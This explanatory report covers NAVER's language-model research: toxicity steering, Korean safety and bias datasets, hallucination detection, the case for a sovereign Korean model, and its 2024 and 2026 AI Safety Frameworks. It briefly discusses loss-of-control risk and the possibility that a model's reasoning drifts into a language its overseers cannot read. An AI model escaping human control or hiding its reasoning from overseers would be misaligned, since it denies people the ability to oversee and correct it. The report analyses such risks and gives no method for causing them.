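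To reduce toxicity, the team had a frozen model write many continuations, and a classifier scored each finished text. A second network, the critic, learned to predict that final score from an unfinished text. When the model writes, the critic adjusts the probabilities of the ten likeliest next words:

new probability ∝ old probability × *V*(text with the word) / *V*(text so far)

*V* is the critic's estimate of the chance that the finished text will be acceptable. Suppose *V* is 0.80 after "My neighbour is a". If adding "rat" would lower *V* to 0.40, the model's probability for "rat" halves. If adding "teacher" would raise it to 0.96, the probability for "teacher" grows by a fifth.

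The researchers tested this on GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, with 10,000 harmless openings. The rate of toxic output was 0.081, compared with 0.520 for GPT-2 alone and 0.128 for DExperts, the best earlier method. The text was also more natural than with DExperts. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 17.0, compared with 32.4 for DExperts and 11.3 for GPT-2 alone.

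Human judges saw a much smaller improvement. In 200 comparisons with plain GPT-2, they found the steered text less toxic 45% of the time and GPT-2's less toxic 37% of the time. The team took the figures for GPT-2 and DExperts from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the tests, so differences in procedure may have exaggerated the automatic result.

The critic also lowered toxicity partly by changing the subject. It promoted words like "application" and "apps", and the researchers suggest that factual topics leave less opportunity for insults. Changing the subject is harmless in a test of random openings, but a user who asked about something else would not want it. The critic slows down every answer, and the team considered training one for a model the size of GPT-3 too expensive. They also note that the method would steer a model towards harmful text if given a bad reward model.

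### SQuARe and KoSBi

To build Korean safety datasets, NAVER's researchers used HyperCLOVA to generate text but still relied on people to judge it. Hwaran Lee is the first author of both resulting papers, and Yoo is not an author of either.

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) deals with ordinary users who ask about sensitive matters. The team collected 18,566 Korean headlines and petition titles and used HyperCLOVA to turn them into questions that are contentious, have an ethical answer or ask for a prediction. HyperCLOVA then generated acceptable and unacceptable answers, and 258 crowd workers labelled the questions and answers, with three workers per item. To get more difficult examples, the team chose answers for which a classifier's predictions kept changing during training. The dataset has about 49,000 sensitive questions, 42,000 acceptable answers and 46,000 unacceptable ones.

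One question is whether to invest in Samsung, and an acceptable answer in the dataset is that share prices are hard to predict, so investors should be careful. Another question is whether school meals should be free, and an acceptable answer is that the issue is important and needs more discussion. That answer seems evasive, though the researchers wanted answers that are "harmless, but non-evasive". Their annotators also often disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable. Their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

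KoSBi covers prejudice against 72 groups in 15 categories, including some particularly relevant in South Korea, such as marital status and region of origin. HyperCLOVA generated pairs of a context and a following sentence, and 200 crowd workers helped label 34,214 of these pairs as safe or unsafe. The context matters because "Yes, that is true" is harmless by itself but not after a claim that some group is always lazy. Classifiers trained on older Korean hate-speech datasets did badly on KoSBi, probably because those datasets contain more open abuse.

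Both teams had a model write eight answers, used a classifier trained on their dataset to pick the safest, and had people judge the result. With SQuARe, unacceptable answers fell from 45.1% to 20.8% for HyperCLOVA and from 22.4% to 7.8% for GPT-3. With KoSBi, unsafe sentences fell by 16.5 percentage points on average across three models. These are large gains for a method that needs no retraining, but each answer takes eight times as much computation to generate, and the filter can't help when all eight are bad. The classifiers also make mistakes, and SQuARe's was right about 75% of the time.

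### Detecting false statements

NAVER's principles for HyperCLOVA X rule out nine kinds of content, including misinformation. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025), by Joosung Lee and colleagues, with Yoo as last author, presents a method for finding false statements in text when nobody knows which model wrote it. The method relies on the fact that one error tends to lead to others. For example, if a biography gives someone the wrong profession, the next sentence may well describe an invented career to match.

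A detector model writes four possible next sentences after the one being checked. It judges whether the original sentence is accurate in light of each, and the method averages the four judgments. The team measured how often a detector ranks a random false sentence as more suspect than a random true one, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 3.1 averaged 68.9% over six datasets when it judged each sentence alone, and 71.1% when it used the possible next sentences. The best combination, with an existing method that also compares several alternative versions of the text, reached 74.8%.

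The improvement is small but appeared with all three detector models the team tried. Like ALMoST, the method relies on a regularity in how models write instead of human checking, and it has a similar weakness. A detector that shares the writer's misconception may continue the false sentence fluently and fail to flag it.

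## The case for a Korean model and NAVER's AI Safety Framework

NAVER's work on Korean bias and sensitive questions belongs to a broader case that South Korea needs language models of its own. In its article on Futurium, NAVER Cloud defines sovereign AI as infrastructure and a model that let a country or company fully own and control its data. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* concentrates on culture. The combined argument has three steps:

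1. Leading models learn mostly from English text, so they carry the norms of English-speaking societies, above all North American ones.
2. They handle Korean language and culture less well, and cost more to use in Korean.
3. A country with another language therefore needs its own model.

Yoo's public statement on the subject is narrower. In its April 2024 press release, NAVER quotes him as saying that a model tailored to one region "can achieve a certain level of proficiency in multiple languages" beyond those intended. He took this as a sign of sovereign AI's potential "to adapt across diverse contexts". Nako Sung went further in the same release, calling HyperCLOVA X a benchmark of sovereign AI and proposing to build models for other countries. Kim Yu-won, NAVER Cloud's chief executive, made a different claim at an Nvidia partner summit in June 2026, saying that the company has "full-stack"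 technology, from AI infrastructure to services (최, 2026, *네이버클라우드, 엔비디아와 '글로벌 AI 팩토리 도약' 선언… 인프라·모델·서비스 전방위 동맹*).

The test results support Yoo's cautious wording. In one test, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would score 33%. HCX-L scored 67% in Vietnamese, 64% in Arabic and 53% in Urdu. It beat the other models in every Asian language tested except Chinese, but the comparison did not include GPT-4. In translation, HCX-L beat GPT-4 from English to Korean but did clearly worse from Korean to Chinese.

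Yoo's point also weakens the second step of the argument, because if a model trained mainly on Korean and English can learn Vietnamese, one trained mainly on English might learn Korean.

### Norms and the price of Korean text

The first step is plausible, but NAVER offers little direct evidence for it. NAVER Cloud's example on Futurium is a Korean meme in which a user asks ChatGPT about the time King Sejong, who ruled in the 15th century, threw a MacBook, and ChatGPT makes up a story about it. ChatGPT failed to reject a false premise, and a model could make the same mistake about George Washington. HCX-L's stereotyped mistakes on KoBBQ also show that Korean training text doesn't guarantee better values.

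The cost argument is more concrete. NAVER Cloud cites an experiment in which GPT-4 cost 347% more to use in Korean than in English, because its tokenizer split Korean into many more pieces. In NAVER's own measurements, the average Korean document took 1,420 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, 1,018 with Google's Gemma tokenizer and 676 with HyperCLOVA X's. At equal prices per token, GPT-4 would cost about twice as much as HyperCLOVA X for the same Korean text. But a foreign developer can fix this with a better tokenizer, and Gemma's already needed fewer tokens than HyperCLOVA X's for Japanese.

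### What KMMLU showed

Many Korean knowledge tests were translations of MMLU, an American test, and so included questions about American law and slang. *KMMLU* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses questions from Korean exams instead. Yoo is the eighth of its nine authors. The team collected 371,002 questions from 533 sources, including civil service tests, trade licences and the university entrance exam, and removed duplicates and faulty items. From the remaining 243,777, they chose 35,030 test questions in 45 subjects, favouring those that human candidates most often got wrong. One question is about the cause of a gas explosion in the city of Daegu.

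GPT-4 scored highest, with 59.95% to HCX-L's 53.40%, but HCX-L did better on Korean history, with 44% to GPT-4's 35%. Two authors judged a sample of 450 questions and found that only 20.4% required specifically Korean knowledge. The rest covered subjects such as mathematics, where a model can rely on what it learned in any language.

NAVER used these results selectively. In the *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report*, HCX-L has the top KMMLU score in a table that omits GPT-4, although the team took other models' scores from the KMMLU paper. Elsewhere, the team cites Son and colleagues to show that HyperCLOVA X beats GPT-4 on the Korean-specific questions. Neither the table nor the citation shows that GPT-4 scored higher overall. Yoo and three other NAVER Cloud researchers also co-wrote KMMLU, so it is not independent support, though anyone can use its public questions and code to test other models.

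HAE-RAE, a test of Korean language and culture, provides better evidence for the second step. HCX-L scored 84% on it and GPT-4 scored 66%. The gap was widest on loan words, where HCX-L scored 82% and GPT-4 scored 38%. The two models were level on reading comprehension, and GPT-4 was slightly ahead on general knowledge. HyperCLOVA X's advantage in 2024 was therefore more in knowing Korean vocabulary and history than in understanding Korean text.

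These scores are too old to show how today's foreign models compare. By 2025, OpenAI's o1 was ahead of HyperCLOVA X THINK on illustrated questions from the Korean entrance exam. The gap in general ability was larger. In December 2025, NAVER's downloadable HyperCLOVA X SEED Think 32B scored 44 on a general index, against 73 for the best models from Google and OpenAI, according to Finejin's *Naver's new AI model ranks second among Korean models in global benchmark*. The index covers reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and programming, but it does not measure Korean knowledge.

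### Whether a country needs its own model

Even if local training text matters, a country can gain much of the benefit by adding it to a foreign model. Yi-34B, a Chinese model, scored 43.90% on KMMLU. After developers expanded its vocabulary to include Korean and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, it scored 50.46%, within three points of HCX-L. Polyglot-Ko, which was trained only on Korean text, did not get above 30% at any size. But its models were small and had a small training budget, so their low scores are weak evidence about Korean pretraining in general.

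Control is a stronger reason to build a national model than culture, because it would still apply if foreign models had perfect Korean. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, point out that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable 5 and that other American models came out late. They expect access to become more restricted. Downloadable models only partly solve this problem, because their developers can tighten the licences or stop releasing new versions. For example, a business that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate with the Chinese company Moonshot before offering Moonshot's Kimi K3.

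### The language a model reasons in

*Cross-lingual Collapse*, by Yoo and colleagues, is about models that stop reasoning in the user's language. A later version, *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), traces the switch to training on problems with checkable answers.

In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that beat the group's average. Each answer's score is

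advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a Korean question eight times (the numbers are invented). Four answers reason in Korean, and one of them is right. Four reason in English, and three are right. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1. The English answers total +2 and the Korean ones −2, so training will favour English even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

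The researchers trained three small models on school mathematics problems in Korean. The accuracy of OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, rose from 7% to 47%, while the share of Korean words in its reasoning fell from 94% to 14%. Qwen 2.5, a more multilingual model, kept reasoning in Korean at first. When the researchers added harder problems, its share of Korean words fell to 14.5% on the school problems and 2.1% on a harder test, where its accuracy rose from 27% to 47%.

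A reward for staying in the requested language limited the drift but reduced the gain in accuracy. The researchers conclude that developers need linguistic diversity in pretraining to prevent the drift, though it may not be enough. This is a better technical argument for Korean pretraining than the King Sejong example. It also matters for safety, because Korean staff who check a model's reasoning may want to read it in Korean. But the main experiments used models of one to three billion parameters, none of them NAVER's, and the most accurate models were often the ones that switched to English.

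### How independent HyperCLOVA X is

South Korea's government has run an elimination contest to develop an "independent AI foundation model". In January 2026 the science ministry dropped NAVER Cloud after the first evaluation because its entry did not meet the independence requirement. NAVER had used weights from Alibaba's Qwen for its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can process. NAVER replied that it had chosen a proven component for compatibility and efficiency, that it had its own vision technology, and that it had developed the core of the model itself. It decided not to try to re-enter the contest. By September, NAVER and other former contestants were pursuing industrial uses of their technology, according to 남 (2026), in *[비욘드IT] 독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*.

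NAVER's reply is reasonable on engineering grounds, since developers often reuse encoders. It also fits the definition on Futurium, which is about control of data and does not require every part to be home-made, but it fits less well with Kim's "full-stack" claim.

NAVER Cloud now works more closely with Nvidia as a member of the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia set up to develop open models with other organisations. *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* (권, 2026) reported in November that NAVER Cloud shares training data, tasks and reinforcement learning environments with the coalition. In return, it combines Nemotron's training techniques with its own data to develop HyperCLOVA X. The next version will have 500 billion parameters, according to *네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다* (현, 2026).

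NAVER has reduced its dependence on American model developers more than its dependence on American technology. It can use Nvidia's methods and still control its model, because Nvidia cannot take back a technique that NAVER has learned. But Nvidia could withhold future chips and software.

### The AI Safety Framework of June 2024

NAVER also treats local culture as a matter of safety. In May 2024 it was one of 16 organisations to sign the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks, define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. NAVER (2024) published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June.

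The framework covers two risks, loss of control and misuse. NAVER defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as using AI to develop biochemical weapons or in other ways that go against its original purpose.

To address the risk of loss of control, NAVER aims to assess "frontier" systems, those with the highest capabilities available now or in the next few years, every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Ordinary "hyperscale" systems need no assessment, and NAVER will decide about future systems later. It does not state which class HyperCLOVA X belongs to. NAVER Cloud calls it a frontier Korean model on Futurium, but a model that scores 44 when the best models score 73 might not meet the framework's definition.

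The sixfold trigger is also unclear, because a model that answers 40% of a test correctly cannot become six times better at it. NAVER suggests using training computation as an indicator. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training tokens, so a model with twice the parameters and three times the tokens would reach the trigger. But capabilities can rise without more pretraining, as HyperCLOVA X THINK's did with its reasoning mode on. More importantly, NAVER names no test for loss of control and no result that would require it to stop.

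For misuse, NAVER sorts systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards:

| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until additional safety measures are in place |
| Special | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

A general chatbot that could help someone make a biochemical weapon would belong in the top right cell of the table, so NAVER would have to restrict that capability before release. The table clearly links risk to action, but NAVER gives no measure of when the need for safeguards becomes high.

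NAVER's Future AI Center brings teams together to discuss possible risks. A risk management working group chooses which issues to raise with the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

On cultural diversity, NAVER commits to training and evaluating models with local data and says it applies the SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ datasets to HyperCLOVA X. A later copy of the framework adds plans to work with other countries on "safe sovereign AI", including tests for risks specific to each culture. This work is useful, but the three datasets cannot show whether a model would help with a biochemical weapon or escape human control.

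### Outside assessment

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for the organisation SaferAI. NAVER got 10% overall and came 11th. The median was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest score, 34%.

NAVER scored 90% for the frequency of its evaluations, where OpenAI got 0%, and 90% for oversight by a board committee. But it got 0% for describing how it would protect a model from theft, 0% for sharing evaluation results and 10% for its policy on pausing development. The researchers also criticised its framework for lacking risk indicators and for not explaining why it included some risks and left out others.

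These scores measure what a company has written down. NAVER may do more in private, or it may not keep to its schedule. The 90% score for frequency is generous if nobody outside NAVER can tell whether the quarterly assessments took place. NAVER's 2025 and 2026 reports on HyperCLOVA X contain no results from these assessments.

### The 2026 revision

NAVER (2026) published version 2.0 of the framework on 7 July, and now calls the 2024 version a beta. The new version covers services, which may combine several models, rather than single models. It aims to protect three groups (users, other members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") in three respects: life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination. NAVER applies the framework through a company-wide consultation process that runs from planning to after launch. It had already used this process for AI Tab,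 a service it unveiled in June, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026). An AI Safety Center, set up in March 2026, oversees the work, and the board still makes the final decisions.

Version 2.0 is more practical than the 2024 version for everyday products but weaker on severe risks. It does not mention loss of control, quarterly assessments or the sixfold trigger, and NAVER does not explain whether the old schedule still applies. It also drops the "do not deploy" category. For the riskiest services, NAVER now requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards. The company says it will check whether a service meets its safety standards, but not what happens if one fails. NAVER made these changes while introducing AI agents that act on a user's behalf, which makes it harder to justify leaving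 out the section on control.

The revision also leaves out NAVER's new work in defence and cybersecurity. NAVER Cloud held a seminar on sovereign AI for defence in June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*). In September the government chose a consortium led by NAVER Cloud to develop a cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*). A model that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Version 2.0 bases its list of high-risk areas on South Korea's AI Basic Act, which exempts AI used only for national defence or security, so some military systems could fall outside the strictest category.

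Neither version of the framework lists its authors, and no available source connects Yoo with writing either one. Song Dae-seop, NAVER's AI safety policy leader, presented version 2.0 in Seoul.
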